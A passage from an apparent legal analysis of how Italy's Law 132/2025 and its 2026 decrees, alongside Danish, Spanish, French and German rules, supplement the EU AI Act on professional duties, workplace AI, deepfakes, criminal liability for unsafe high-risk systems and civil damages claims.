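The decree seems to have changed less for health care and the professions. The Italian government's draft of July 2026 has a chapter on AI in education, the professions, work, health and public administration, but its title mentions only the powers of the authorities and the use of AI in training. Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026), a government press release, likewise presents the national AI strategy as dependent on training. In Law 132/2025, parliament had instructed the government to provide for courses run by professional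 bodies and to allow fees that reflect the responsibility and risk of using AI.

The draft is an imperfect guide to the final decree, which has 54 articles instead of the draft's 51, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026). But nothing suggests that the decree removed the doctor's final say or the duty to inform clients.

A separate Italian decree, still a draft in July 2026, covers people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers. Under the text quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro*, only a human may suspend a courier's account or end the contract, and a decision that breaks this rule is void. The text also requires platforms to explain an automated decision in writing within 15 days of a request.

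The requirement for a human decision in this case comes from the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which binds every member state and sets 2 December 2026 as the deadline for national laws. When the EU legislates for a single sector, it is thus willing to reserve decisions to people regardless of the AI Act's risk classes. That helps Italy argue that its own sector rules are compatible with the Act.

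### One assistant in Milan and Munich

Lawyers at a firm with offices in Milan and Munich might use the same AI assistant to draft contracts and letters. The tool is not high-risk, because private lawyers use it, not a court. The firm therefore has few duties under the AI Act in either city. It must support AI literacy among its staff, but it need not label a letter that a lawyer has checked and signed.

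In Milan, the firm must tell its clients about the AI assistant, and its lawyers must keep the assistant to a supporting role. Law 132/2025 does not prescribe how or when to tell clients, but the engagement letter is the natural place. Saying only that the firm "may use AI" would hardly be exhaustive. A careful firm would name the tool, explain what it does and confirm that a lawyer reviews the result.

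German law has no counterpart to this duty. The Munich office must protect professional secrecy when it sends client data to the software vendor, and in some cases this requires the client's consent. But the same rules would apply if it sent the data to an outside translation agency. If no secret leaves the firm and the client does not ask, the Munich lawyers can generally use the assistant without telling the client.

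Article 11 of Law 132/2025 requires employers to notify workers about AI tools only in the cases covered by a 1997 decree, as amended. The decree covers fully automated systems that inform decisions about hiring, managing, assessing or monitoring workers. A drafting assistant does none of these things, so the notice duty probably does not apply to it. Bokszczanin-Gołaś reads Article 11 as covering all workplace AI and requiring consultation with unions, but the published text contains neither requirement.

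Article 42 of Decree 179/2026 is more likely to apply, because the assistant changes how lawyers and secretaries do their work. If it does, the Milan office should include the assistant in its risk assessment and tell staff about risks such as heavier workloads or overreliance on faulty drafts. If a partner starts using the assistant's logs to rate associates, Article 41's rules on human decisions and explanations will also apply.

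In Munich, the firm's duties depend largely on whether the employees have elected a works council. If they have, the firm must inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes. The council also has a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and German courts interpret this right broadly. It will usually cover an AI assistant with personal accounts and usage logs, so the firm needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before introducing one.

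A works council's power to block an AI tool can depend on how the tool is set up. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, so the employer could not see what they did with it.

Italy has a similar rule requiring a union agreement or official authorisation for remote monitoring, but it exempts the tools that workers use to do their job. The Milan office can therefore probably introduce the assistant without anyone's agreement. For this product, Italian law gives clients more than German law does, but gives organised staff less. The firm could satisfy the Italian client rule by sending the same notice from both offices, but it would still need the works council's consent in Munich.

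### Likenesses and labels in other states

In 2025 the Danish government proposed regulating deepfakes through copyright law by giving everyone a right over digital imitations of their body, face and voice. Sharing a realistic imitation of someone with the public would require that person's consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. Satire and parody would remain lawful. The government planned to bring the right into force on 31 March 2026, but parliament may not have kept to that date.

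The Danish right would go well beyond the disclosure duty in Article 50 of the AI Act. An advertiser who clearly labels an actor's cloned voice in a commercial complies with Article 50, but under the Danish proposal the actor could still demand its removal and seek compensation. The right would also bind private individuals, not only professional users.

Denmark would have good arguments that the AI Act does not pre-empt its proposed right against digital imitations. The proposal covers imitations however people make them, so it is not clearly specific to AI, and it protects a personal right that the Act does not regulate. Placing the right in copyright law may also help, because the country-of-origin rule for online services does not apply to copyright and related rights. But the Court of Justice considers what a right does as well as which statute contains it, and a right over one's own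 face is closer to privacy than to authorship, so that exception may not apply.

Italy has made it a crime to cause harm by spreading deepfakes, so the same video could lead to a prosecution there and a civil claim in Denmark.

Spain's bill on the good use and governance of AI mainly concerns labelling and fines. The government approved a preliminary draft on 11 March 2025, and Bokszczanin-Gołaś still treats it as a draft in 2026. It would punish those who fail to label images, sound or video that AI has generated or altered. Bokszczanin-Gołaś calls it the most ambitious of the national projects and puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

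The Spanish bill's duty to label deepfakes would largely repeat Article 50 of the AI Act and attach a penalty, as an implementing law should. The Act's maximum fine of 7% of turnover applies to banned practices, and the maximum for breaches of Article 50 is lower. When the Spanish government announced the draft, it also put missing labels in a lower category than banned practices, with smaller fines. If the final law required labels on harmless content that Article 50 does not cover, it would create a new duty, and Spain would face the objections that led Italy to delete its own rule on marking broadcasts.

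Spain and France both adopted AI duties for particular sectors in 2021, before the AI Act. Spain's Workers' Statute obliges employers to tell works councils about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms and AI systems that affect working conditions or access to jobs. In France, a health professional who uses a medical device based on machine learning must make sure that the patient knows about it and, where appropriate, learns of the interpretation it produced. The French rule is more precise than Article 7 of the Italian law because it identifies who must inform the patient.

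### Whether Italy adds too little or too much

Bokszczanin-Gołaś, writing in the law journal *Studia Iuridica Lublinensia*, argues mainly that Law 132/2025 adds too little. The criticism covers Article 3(5) as well as the sector rules. The new observatory on AI and work has no budget or enforcement powers, and the planned national AI platform for health care has no standards for exchanging data with other systems. The law does not specify how its rules fit with data protection law. It also gives unions, companies and civil society no seat on its coordination committee and does not require parliament to review whether the law works. Bokszczanin-Gołaś notes that Spain and Germany planned regular reviews of their own laws.

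The article also objects that much of the law had no effect because the government had not issued the necessary decrees. The two decrees of autumn 2026 have partly addressed this problem. The observatory's lack of money is harder to fix because the law requires the observatory to operate within existing resources.

The same article also makes the opposite complaint, describing the health rule as too blunt, the rule on courts as an obstacle to shortening Italy's very long civil proceedings, and the employment duties as a heavy burden on small firms. The first criticism has merit, but the other two rest partly on provisions that are not in the law, such as a duty to consult unions.

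Both criticisms apply to the duty to inform clients. The duty has no minimum threshold, so a conscientious architect or accountant must explain even trivial tools to every client. Yet Article 13 sets no fine for professionals who fail to do so, and clients will rarely discover the omission. The professional bodies could discipline their members, but in practice the burden falls mostly on those who would have been open anyway. A duty limited to AI that substantially shapes the advice, with a stated penalty, would require less paperwork and protect clients better.

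Decree 179/2026 gives workers a remedy that the AI Act does not provide, and it took effect more than a year before the Act's own duties for workplace AI, so the criticism that Italy adds too little on employment is no longer convincing. Law 132/2025 still requires officials, judges and doctors to take the final decision themselves, but its sector rules do not state what happens to a benefit refusal, a judgment or a diagnosis if they leave it to an AI system. Citizens and litigants have to rely on the ordinary grounds for appeal, and patients on the law of medical negligence.

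## Criminal liability for unsafe AI

A company that neglects the safety of a high-risk system risks a fine under the AI Act, and in Italy the people responsible also risk prison. Decree 160/2026 added Article 437-bis to the Criminal Code on 30 September 2026. The article punishes anyone who omits safety measures for a high-risk system, or tampers with one, if this creates a concrete danger to people or to the state, whether or not anyone is harmed.

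The new crime directly follows Article 437, under which people who fail to install devices that prevent accidents at work face up to five years in prison. In its explanatory report on the draft decree, the Italian government stresses the similarity. Both articles mainly punish people who were responsible for a source of danger and failed to take a precaution.

### The elements of the crime

The draft applies to "anyone" who omits the measures while designing, training, producing, marketing or professionally using a system. The government chose these phases to cover every operator with duties under the AI Act, including importers and distributors. Those operators are usually companies, which cannot be imprisoned, so prosecutors have to identify the engineer, product manager or director who could have adopted the measure but did not.

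The crime of omission covers only high-risk systems. The decree takes its definitions from Article 3 of the AI Act, and the explanatory report wrongly assumes that Article 3 defines "high-risk system". Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, therefore uses the classification in Article 6. A judge will probably do the same, but it was careless to base a crime on a term the decree leaves undefined.

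Article 6 also makes some cases uncertain. A system for a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it barely influences the decision. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Providers assess for themselves whether it applies. Under general Italian criminal law, an honest mistake about a rule outside the criminal law can exclude intent, so a provider who sincerely misclassified a system would probably be liable only for gross negligence, if at all.

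The omission must concern either technical safety measures or human oversight. The technical measures are those that would prevent the system from malfunctioning or prevent others from altering how it works. For an AI-controlled infusion pump, a fixed upper limit on the dose is a technical measure, and assigning a nurse to respond to its alarms is human oversight.

The draft text quoted in Meta's *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act*, a submission to parliament from July 2026, requires the technical measures to be both *previste* (prescribed) and *idonee* (suitable). If a measure must be prescribed, a judge cannot convict someone for leaving out a precaution that no rule required. Summaries of the published decree keep this condition: NT+ Diritto refers to measures "previste" for high-risk systems, and Studio Cataldi to measures that such systems require.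 The explanatory report mentions only suitability.

The danger must be concrete, meaning that the omission actually endangered someone in the case before the court. Suppose a hospital disables the alarm on an AI patient monitor. Nobody has committed this crime if the ward is empty. But if a patient's oxygen level falls and the monitor gives no warning, the crime may be complete even if a passing nurse notices in time.

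### Intent, gross negligence and prison terms

The basic offence requires intent, but it is unclear whether the intent must extend to the danger. A clinic director who stops human review to save money intends the omission but seldom wants to endanger a patient. If danger is an element of the crime, the prosecutor must prove that the director at least foresaw and accepted it. The explanatory report describes danger as something on which punishment depends, which could make it one of the conditions of punishment that, under Italian law, a defendant need not have intended. Courts will probably still treat danger as an element, because the Constitutional Court requires personal fault for whatever makes conduct seriously wrong, which here is mostly the danger.

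The draft also punishes gross negligence, with a sentence reduced by a sixth to a third. The government excluded ordinary negligence because it did not want every departure from a technical standard to be a crime in a fast-changing field. It cites a 2017 rule on medical malpractice as its model. But that rule protects doctors who follow recognised clinical guidelines, and AI engineers have few comparable guidelines. Rinaldini approves of the restriction to gross negligence but worries that courts will interpret the term broadly and punish people who were not really at fault.

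| Conduct | Danger to life or individual safety | Danger to state security |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional omission | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Grossly negligent omission (calculated from the draft's reduction) | 8 months to 4 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months to 6 years 8 months |
| Tampering | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

In the draft, the higher terms also applied to danger to public safety, such as a fault that threatens everyone on a railway line. NT+ Diritto places public safety in the lower range, and Studio Cataldi mentions an increase only for state security. Either the government narrowed the provision before publishing it or both summaries simplify it.

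Another late change concerns professional users of AI, such as hospitals and employers. According to Rinaldini, the version that the government approved on 4 August 2026 has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight. Neither summary of the published decree describes that rule. If it replaces the general offence for these users, a manager who negligently forgot to assign a supervisor commits no crime. If it only sets a different sentence, gross negligence may still be enough for a conviction. The first interpretation is more plausible, because the basic offence already requires intent and the word "intentionally" would otherwise add little. In Italian criminal law, the word can even exclude people who merely accepted a risk.

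The tampering offence carries heavier sentences than the omission offence. According to the explanatory report, it targets outsiders without lawful control of the system, such as a hacker who manipulates the AI that runs a waterworks. The Italian government argues that it would be illogical to punish a negligent operator and spare the attacker.

That is sensible policy, but parliament had asked for crimes centred on the failure to take safety measures. A defendant could argue that the tampering offence exceeds the powers parliament delegated, and the Constitutional Court would have to decide. Picotti (2025) had criticised the delegation for its lack of clear criteria, which makes its limits harder to establish. Even if the Court annulled the offence, hackers would still be liable under Italy's existing computer crime laws.

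### Company liability

Since 2001, Italian companies have been liable in the criminal courts for certain crimes that their managers and staff commit. Decree 160/2026 adds the offence in Article 437-bis to those crimes by inserting a new Article 25-vicies into Decree 231/2001.

The crime must have been in the company's interest or to its advantage. For an omission, Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* gives the examples of saving on safety checks or staff and getting a product to market sooner. Using an outside supplier does not automatically protect the company. A company can defend itself by proving that it had adopted and effectively applied a suitable compliance programme, which Italian lawyers call an organisational model.

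A court can hold the company liable even if nobody identifies the individual offender. Rinaldini considers this especially important for AI, where many people inside and outside a firm develop, configure and supervise the same system. However, Decree 231 does not apply to the state or to most public bodies, so a court can fine a private clinic under it, but not a public hospital, for the same omission.

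The fine for an offence under Article 437-bis is between 600 and 1,000 quotas, each worth between €258 and €1,549. The judge sets the number of quotas mainly according to the seriousness of the offence, and the value of each according to the company's finances. Before any reduction, the fine can therefore range from €154,800 to €1,549,000. Companies that repair the damage and improve their controls before trial can get a reduction.

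The AI Act caps fines for breaches of the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones.

| Company's annual turnover | AI Act maximum | Italian company fine before reductions |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €60,000 | €154,800 to €1,549,000 |
| €40 million (medium-sized firm) | €1.2 million | €154,800 to €1,549,000 |
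| €10 billion | €300 million | €154,800 to €1,549,000 |

For the largest company in the table, the Italian fine is tiny compared with the AI Act's, but for the smallest, even the lowest Italian fine is more than two and a half times the Act's maximum. The two laws punish somewhat different conduct, since the Act's fines can apply even when no one is endangered, but the quota system clearly weighs most heavily on small developers.

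The government justified the range by comparing it with company fines for deaths and serious injuries at work, but the comparison gives it little support. A company faces 250 to 500 quotas if an ordinary safety breach negligently kills a worker, and 1,000 only in an aggravated class of cases. Under Article 25-vicies, the fine for endangering one person through a high-risk AI system is at least 600 quotas, apparently even if the omission was only grossly negligent and nobody was hurt.

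Large companies have more reason to fear the other sanctions. A court can suspend or revoke licences, bar the company from public contracts, exclude it from subsidies or forbid it to advertise, generally for three months to two years. The government left out a complete ban on doing business because it considered this disproportionate. For a firm that sells diagnostic software to public hospitals, two years without public contracts would probably cost far more than €1.5 million.

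Once the high-risk duties apply, the same company could also face an AI Act fine for the same failure. Under Recital 168 of the Act, states should respect the principle that nobody is punished twice for the same offence. The Court of Justice accepts parallel proceedings only under strict conditions, including coordination between the authorities and a proportionate total penalty.

### Deepfakes and AI as an aggravating circumstance

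Italy had already added AI to its criminal law a year earlier. According to Vaccari, Article 26 of Law 132/2025 made those changes, which include a new Article 612-quater of the Criminal Code. Anyone who causes unjust harm to someone by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voice recordings of that person without consent now faces one to five years in prison. The offence only covers material that could deceive people about whether it is genuine.

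The crime in Article 612-quater requires actual harm, unlike Article 437-bis, and it applies to any AI system. Rinaldini notes that sending the material to a single person can be enough. A clearly labelled video will usually fall outside the crime, because viewers know it is artificial. Someone who complies with the labelling duty in Article 50 of the AI Act is therefore unlikely to be liable under Article 612-quater. Victims generally have to file a complaint before prosecutors can act.

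Decree 160/2026 made companies liable for this crime too, with fines of 200 to 700 quotas, or €51,600 to €1,084,300. For example, an advertising agency that clones an actor's voice to save on fees could be liable. The draft also states expressly that when a court orders online intermediaries to remove illegal content, the order can cover material made with AI.

Law 132/2025 also made the use of AI an aggravating circumstance for crimes in general if the AI was an insidious means of committing the crime, made it harder for the victim or the authorities to defend against the crime, or worsened its consequences. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to get money from her father could receive a sentence up to a third longer. Picotti also describes special aggravating circumstances for interference with political rights and for market manipulation, and a new copyright offence for extracting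 data for AI systems. None of these rules requires a provider to build its product differently for Italy, so they create little conflict with the AI Act.

### Meta's objections

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, asked parliament to narrow draft Article 437-bis. It has a stake in the law because it develops AI and sells advertising in Italy, although it is unclear from its submission whether it provides or deploys any high-risk system.

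Meta describes parts of the draft incorrectly. It says the penalty for endangering people's lives, whether by omission or by tampering, is three to ten years in prison. According to the explanatory report, that range applied only to tampering that endangered public safety or the state. Meta also complains that companies face the full range of disqualifications, but the draft left out the most severe one. Meta's main legal arguments do not depend on these mistakes.

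Meta argues that the AI Act provides only for administrative sanctions, and that its system of fines is complete and was chosen deliberately over three years of negotiations. The Act sets limits only for administrative fines, but Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down "penalties and other enforcement measures" and allows non-monetary measures, without excluding criminal ones.

Recital 168 does not support Meta either. The company quotes it as requiring effective, proportionate and dissuasive sanctions that take account of the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. This quotation joins two separate passages, one on penalties in general and another on how to calculate a fine.

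Another reason the Act contains no prison terms is institutional. The EU harmonises criminal offences mainly through directives under Article 83 of the treaty, so a market regulation based on Article 114 was unlikely to include them. Criminal law otherwise remains largely a national matter, as Meta partly concedes.

Meta could have made a better argument by comparing the AI Act with other EU laws. A recital of the GDPR expressly allows criminal penalties, as does the EU directive on lifts for serious infringements, while the AI Act contains no such statement. But these texts also show that EU lawmakers see no contradiction between common market rules and national criminal penalties. The AI Act would need clearer wording to ban such penalties.

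National criminal law must respect EU law. In *Placanica* (2007), the Court of Justice held that Italy could not punish people for lacking a betting licence that it had refused them in breach of EU law. By the same reasoning, Italy may punish breaches of the AI Act but may not use a criminal statute to impose a technical requirement that the Act does not allow.

The law does not define "suitable" measures. The Italian constitution requires crimes to be defined precisely enough for people to know in advance what is forbidden. Meta argues that developers cannot know this from the draft, because it refers to no harmonised standards and gives no safe harbour to those who follow them. Judges without technical expertise would decide after the event which measures had been suitable, and two courts might judge the same system differently.

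This is the most convincing of Meta's objections, because most of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI are still missing. In 1996, the Italian Constitutional Court dealt with a similar problem in a rule that required employers to reduce noise as far as was practicable. It upheld the rule by interpreting it to require only the technology and precautions generally used in the industry. A court could read Article 437-bis the same way, and the word "prescribed" would narrow it further. That reading might save the provision, but generally accepted practice is much harder to identify for AI triage than for factory noise.

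Whether a firm that complies in 26 states could be prosecuted in the 27th depends on the standard the judge applies. If the crime covers only measures that EU law prescribes, a firm that complies with the Act has adopted them and is safe. The Italian government supports this reading when it says the criminal provisions are meant to make the regulation's requirements effective. If a judge can demand more, Meta is right that the firm could be prosecuted, but the extra demand would probably conflict with the Act's full harmonisation of requirements for high-risk systems. Article 3(5) of Law 132/2025 gives the judge another reason not to demand more.

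The objection also overstates how well compliance protects a firm from prosecution outside Italy. If an AI system kills a patient, prosecutors in any member state can investigate someone for negligent homicide, and compliance with product rules is rarely a complete defence. Italy differs mainly in allowing an AI-specific prosecution before anyone has been hurt.

Meta also warns that "altering" a system could include routine updates and testing. The explanatory report, the requirement of intent and the article's title, which refers to unlawful alteration, suggest that it does not, but an explicit exemption for authorised changes would have had no drawback.

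Meta also objects that developers could be held liable for alterations they cannot prevent once customers have the system. This is a fair objection where attackers are determined. But the AI Act itself will require high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter them, so a duty to prepare for such attacks is not unique to Italian law.

One of Meta's proposed amendments would have limited the crime to breaches of a specific AI Act duty that already applied to the defendant's role. This would have largely resolved the objections about precision and harmonisation, but the crime would have covered almost no conduct until December 2027.

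### The gap before the EU duties apply

The AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and systems already on the market can stay exempt for longer. An Italian prosecutor may therefore have to prove that someone omitted safety measures for a high-risk system even though the EU's list of measures does not yet bind that person.

A defendant can argue that "prescribed" means prescribed by the AI Act, so nobody can commit the offence by omission until the Act's duties apply. This fits the rule that courts must interpret criminal statutes strictly. But NT+ Diritto and Studio Cataldi report no separate starting date for the crime, and the government is unlikely to have meant to create a crime that nobody could commit by omission for over a year.

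If a prosecutor proposes using the AI Act's future duties as the standard now, a judge should reject the proposal. It would turn those duties into criminal duties before they bind anyone under EU law, and it would defeat the delay the EU agreed in the Digital Omnibus.

The best solution is to count only measures that another rule already requires of the defendant. The crime's effects then vary widely by sector.

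Hospitals already have many such rules. Medical device law requires manufacturers to make their software safe and supply instructions. Since October 2025, Article 7 of Law 132/2025 has also reserved medical decisions to doctors and required regular checks of AI used in health care. Suppose a private clinic lets software rank emergency patients overnight and, to save money, stops having a doctor review the ranking, although the manufacturer's instructions require it. A man with a heart attack waits two hours and survives. The prosecutor can cite the instructions and Article 7 without relying on the AI Act. If the director knew of the danger and accepted it, a conviction is conceivable even in 2026.

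The case becomes much weaker if the clinic followed the instructions and the software failed because its training data included too few women. The AI Act's rules on data quality cover this problem in detail, but they do not yet apply. The prosecutor would have to rely on the more general safety requirements for medical devices and prove that the manufacturer had grossly neglected them.

Rinaldini points out that an ordinary company may be using a high-risk system without working in a high-risk sector, for example when it filters job applications with software. Until December 2027, the rules for such a company come mainly from data protection and discrimination law, which barely cover technical safety. Even after that date, a recruiter will hardly ever commit this crime, because unfair rejection can ruin a career but does not normally put anyone's life or physical safety in concrete danger.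 An exception might be a tool that selects airline pilots without taking their medical certificates into account.

The same is true of most systems that mark exams or score creditworthiness. In practice, Article 437-bis applies to AI in places such as hospitals, factories, transport and power grids, a much smaller group of systems than the term "high-risk" suggests.

The ban on retroactive punishment also protects some developers. An engineer who finished designing a system in 2025 cannot go to prison for what the design left out. A company director who knows of the defect and keeps selling the system after 30 September 2026 has less protection, because marketing is one of the phases the crime covers.

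### Criminal penalties in other member states

Meta told parliament that Denmark was the only other member state so far to include criminal provisions in its AI Act legislation, and that these were limited to fines. The Danish fines are a poor precedent for Italian prison terms because they stand in for administrative fines, which Denmark's legal system generally does not let regulators impose. Danish courts impose them as criminal penalties instead, and Article 99(9) of the AI Act accommodates this by letting national courts impose the fines. A company convicted in Denmark therefore receives roughly the penalty that a regulator would impose elsewhere. Denmark's example still shows that the Act can coexist with criminal enforcement, which weakens the claim that the Act's sanctions must be purely administrative.

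If general criminal laws count, Italy is less isolated than Meta suggests. In France, deliberately breaching a specific safety duty is punishable by up to a year in prison if it exposes someone to an immediate risk of death or serious injury. Germany's Product Safety Act sets the same maximum for certain intentional breaches that endanger life or health. Neither law mentions AI, but both could in principle apply to the maker of a dangerous AI-controlled machine.

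The Italian crime carries up to five years in prison for an intentional omission that endangers one person. A manager who removes a safeguard from a machine could therefore face five years in Italy, but one year for the same act in France or Germany. The Italian crime also covers gross negligence, whereas the French and German offences require a deliberate breach.

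## Civil liability for harm caused by AI

The AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, but it has no rules on damages. Compensation for harm caused by an AI system therefore depends mostly on national law, except where EU law on matters such as defective products or data protection provides a claim.

The basic national rule is usually fault-based liability, under which the claimant must prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused damage. In Italy, this rule is Article 2043 of the Civil Code, which applies to harm from AI where no special rule does, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). AI makes fault and causation hard to prove because the defendant holds the evidence in its logs and technical files. Even with those files, an expert may be unable to tell why a model gave a particular person a low score.

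### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims outside contract. It would have let courts order a provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence once the claimant had shown that the claim was plausible. People could have asked for an order before suing if the provider or user had refused to give them the evidence. If a defendant ignored the order, the court would have presumed a breach of the relevant duty of care unless the defendant proved otherwise.

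The proposal also included a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. It had three main conditions:

1. The defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. For providers of high-risk systems, only breaches of certain AI Act requirements counted, such as those on data quality and human oversight.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
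3. The claimant had proved that the output led to the damage.

If a vendor had trained recruitment software on bad data, for example, a court could have presumed that the data caused an applicant's low score. The applicant would still have had to prove that the low score led to the rejection.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Critics had called the directive premature because the EU had only just adopted the AI Act and new rules on defective products. That same week, US vice-president JD Vance attacked European regulation at an AI summit in Paris. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, suspected pressure from industry lobbyists. The timing makes that plausible, but the negotiations had stalled long before the summit.

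Damages rules would have differed between member states even if the EU had adopted the directive, because it set only a minimum and let states adopt rules more favourable to claimants. Italy could have adopted most of its present rules anyway. The directive's withdrawal matters more in states that have done nothing to help claimants with AI cases.

### What the Product Liability Directive harmonises

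The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software and AI systems and removes the €500 threshold for damages, as Chambers notes. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must transpose it by that date. Italy's government sent its draft implementing decree to parliament on 7 August, according to the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante attuazione della direttiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2026).

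Under the directive, manufacturers are liable even if they were not at fault. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. It must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, or if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. It must presume causation if the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

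The directive is a maximum harmonisation measure, so within its scope states may not adopt stricter or laxer rules unless it expressly allows them. The Court of Justice read the earlier directive of 1985 the same way in *González Sánchez* (2002), a Spanish case about an infected blood transfusion. A patient injured by a defective surgical robot should therefore find much the same product liability rules in Milan and Munich.

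Many AI claims fall outside the directive:

- **Other kinds of harm.** The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the claimant used it only for work, and loss of data, unless the claimant used the data for work at all. A recital excludes purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination as grounds for liability in themselves.
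- **Claims by companies.** Only people can claim for their own losses.
- **Claims against users.** A hospital or employer that merely uses a product is not its manufacturer.
- **Claims on other grounds.** National law still governs claims for breach of contract or for fault, even against the manufacturer.
- **Non-commercial open-source software.** The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.
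- **Older products.** The 1985 directive still applies to these, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software on its own.

### The civil rules in Decree 160/2026

Italy has partly filled the gap that the withdrawn proposal left. According to NT+ Diritto, the published decree gives claimants four new tools: access to technical documentation, a presumption of causation, the option of suing in a court near their home, and direct action against the defendant's insurer.

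The Italian government explained the details in its report on the June draft, where it acknowledged drawing on the withdrawn EU proposal and competition law. The published decree has 22 articles, as the draft did. Fragala, in *Italy's AI framework*, places the new evidence rules in Article 17, where the draft had them.

Under draft Article 17, claimants can seek disclosure in any damages case about the use of an AI system, regardless of whether the system is high-risk or the parties have a contract. They must first present facts that make the claim plausible, including a link between the system's output and the damage. The judge can then order the other side or a third party to produce specific evidence, such as logs, risk management records, technical documentation or information on human oversight. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge must protect trade secrets.

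If a defendant refuses to produce these kinds of documents, the judge must, under the draft, treat the claimant's allegations as admitted after considering all the other evidence. Studio Cataldi reports only that the judge may take a refusal into account. The government may have softened the rule, or the summary may simplify it. A third party that refuses faces a fine of €1,500 to €10,000, which a large software vendor might be willing to pay to avoid disclosure. Claimants therefore have good reason to sue the vendor as well as the company that used the software.

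Draft Article 18 presumes that a breach of the AI Act caused the damage, unless the defendant proves otherwise. The claimant must still prove the breach and fault. Under draft Article 19, even certified compliance with the Act does not by itself exclude liability, though it remains evidence in the defendant's favour.

| | Withdrawn EU proposal | Italian draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Fault-based, outside contract | Disclosure: all damages claims over AI; presumption: claims based on a breach of the AI Act |
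| Systems open to disclosure | High-risk | All |
| Refusal to disclose | Court presumes a breach of duty | Court treats allegations as admitted, for the main documents |
| Presumed link | From fault to output | From breach to damage |
| Limits on the presumption | Duty meant to prevent such damage; breach likely to have influenced the output | None stated |
| Compliance with the AI Act | No general rule | No defence by itself |

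Italy's presumption is more generous than the EU proposal's because it covers every step from the breach to the damage. It is narrower in one respect, since the EU proposal also covered some breaches of duties outside the AI Act.

Claims under the Product Liability Directive and the GDPR remain governed by their own rules under the decree. The decree also keeps the burden of proving fault on the claimant. This helps Italy's legal position because *González Sánchez* allows national claims alongside the directive if they rest on a different basis, such as fault. If Italy had presumed fault too, its rules for claims against manufacturers would have looked much more like a second product liability regime.

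The AI Act probably does not pre-empt the decree's civil rules either. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability, which suggests that the Act was not meant to settle liability. The decree's rule on compliance is the most open to challenge, because a judge who finds a compliant provider negligent for leaving out a safeguard is requiring more of its product than the Act does.

The right to sue an insurer directly may help fewer people than it seems. The government modelled it on car insurance, which drivers must have, but NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) points out that the draft did not make AI cover compulsory. Insurers may also be reluctant to offer it. In Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, Antonio Rosario De Pascalis, head of research at the Italian insurance regulator Ivass, warned that insurers lack the data to price these risks. A single flaw in a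 model that thousands of companies use could also produce many claims at once.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose that in 2028 a retailer in Milan uses new software to rank 1,000 applicants for one job and interviews the top 50. The software misreads CVs laid out in two columns and ignores half of one applicant's qualifications. The vendor never tested it on that layout. Recruitment software is high-risk under the AI Act, as the National Law Review notes, so by then the vendor must comply with the Act's rules on accuracy and testing.

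The applicant cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, because losing the chance of a job is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover. The applicant has to sue the vendor for fault instead.

| Point to prove | Italy | State with ordinary fault rules |
|---|---|---|
| A real chance of the job | Applicant | Applicant |
| Breach of the AI Act | Applicant, with the new disclosure orders | Applicant, with whatever disclosure national law allows |
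| Fault | Applicant | Applicant |
| The breach caused the loss | Vendor must disprove it | Applicant |

In both countries the applicant starts with little more than a rejection email. The AI Act will let applicants ask an employer what part a high-risk system played in the decision, and the GDPR gives them a right to information about fully automated decisions. If the applicant also finds several well-qualified people who used the same CV template and were rejected within minutes, an Italian judge could consider the claim plausible and order the vendor to produce its test records. If these show that nobody tested the system on a common CV layout, the applicant has good evidence of both breach and fault.

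The vendor must then prove that the mistake made no difference, for example by running all 1,000 CVs through a corrected version of the software. If the applicant still ranks 400th, the claim fails. In the other state, the applicant would have to make that comparison without having the software or the other 999 CVs.

Ordinary fault rules also vary between countries. French courts can order a party to hand over evidence before a lawsuit begins. German tort law generally compensates negligently caused financial loss only if the defendant breached a statute meant to protect people like the claimant, so a court would first have to decide whether the AI Act's testing rules qualify.

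Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs the claim, including any legal presumptions, even if the vendor is based elsewhere. A Munich vendor would probably face the Italian presumption if an applicant sued over a job in Milan, but not if the same job were in Munich. The court hearing the case applies its own disclosure rules, which gives the applicant a reason to sue in Italy.

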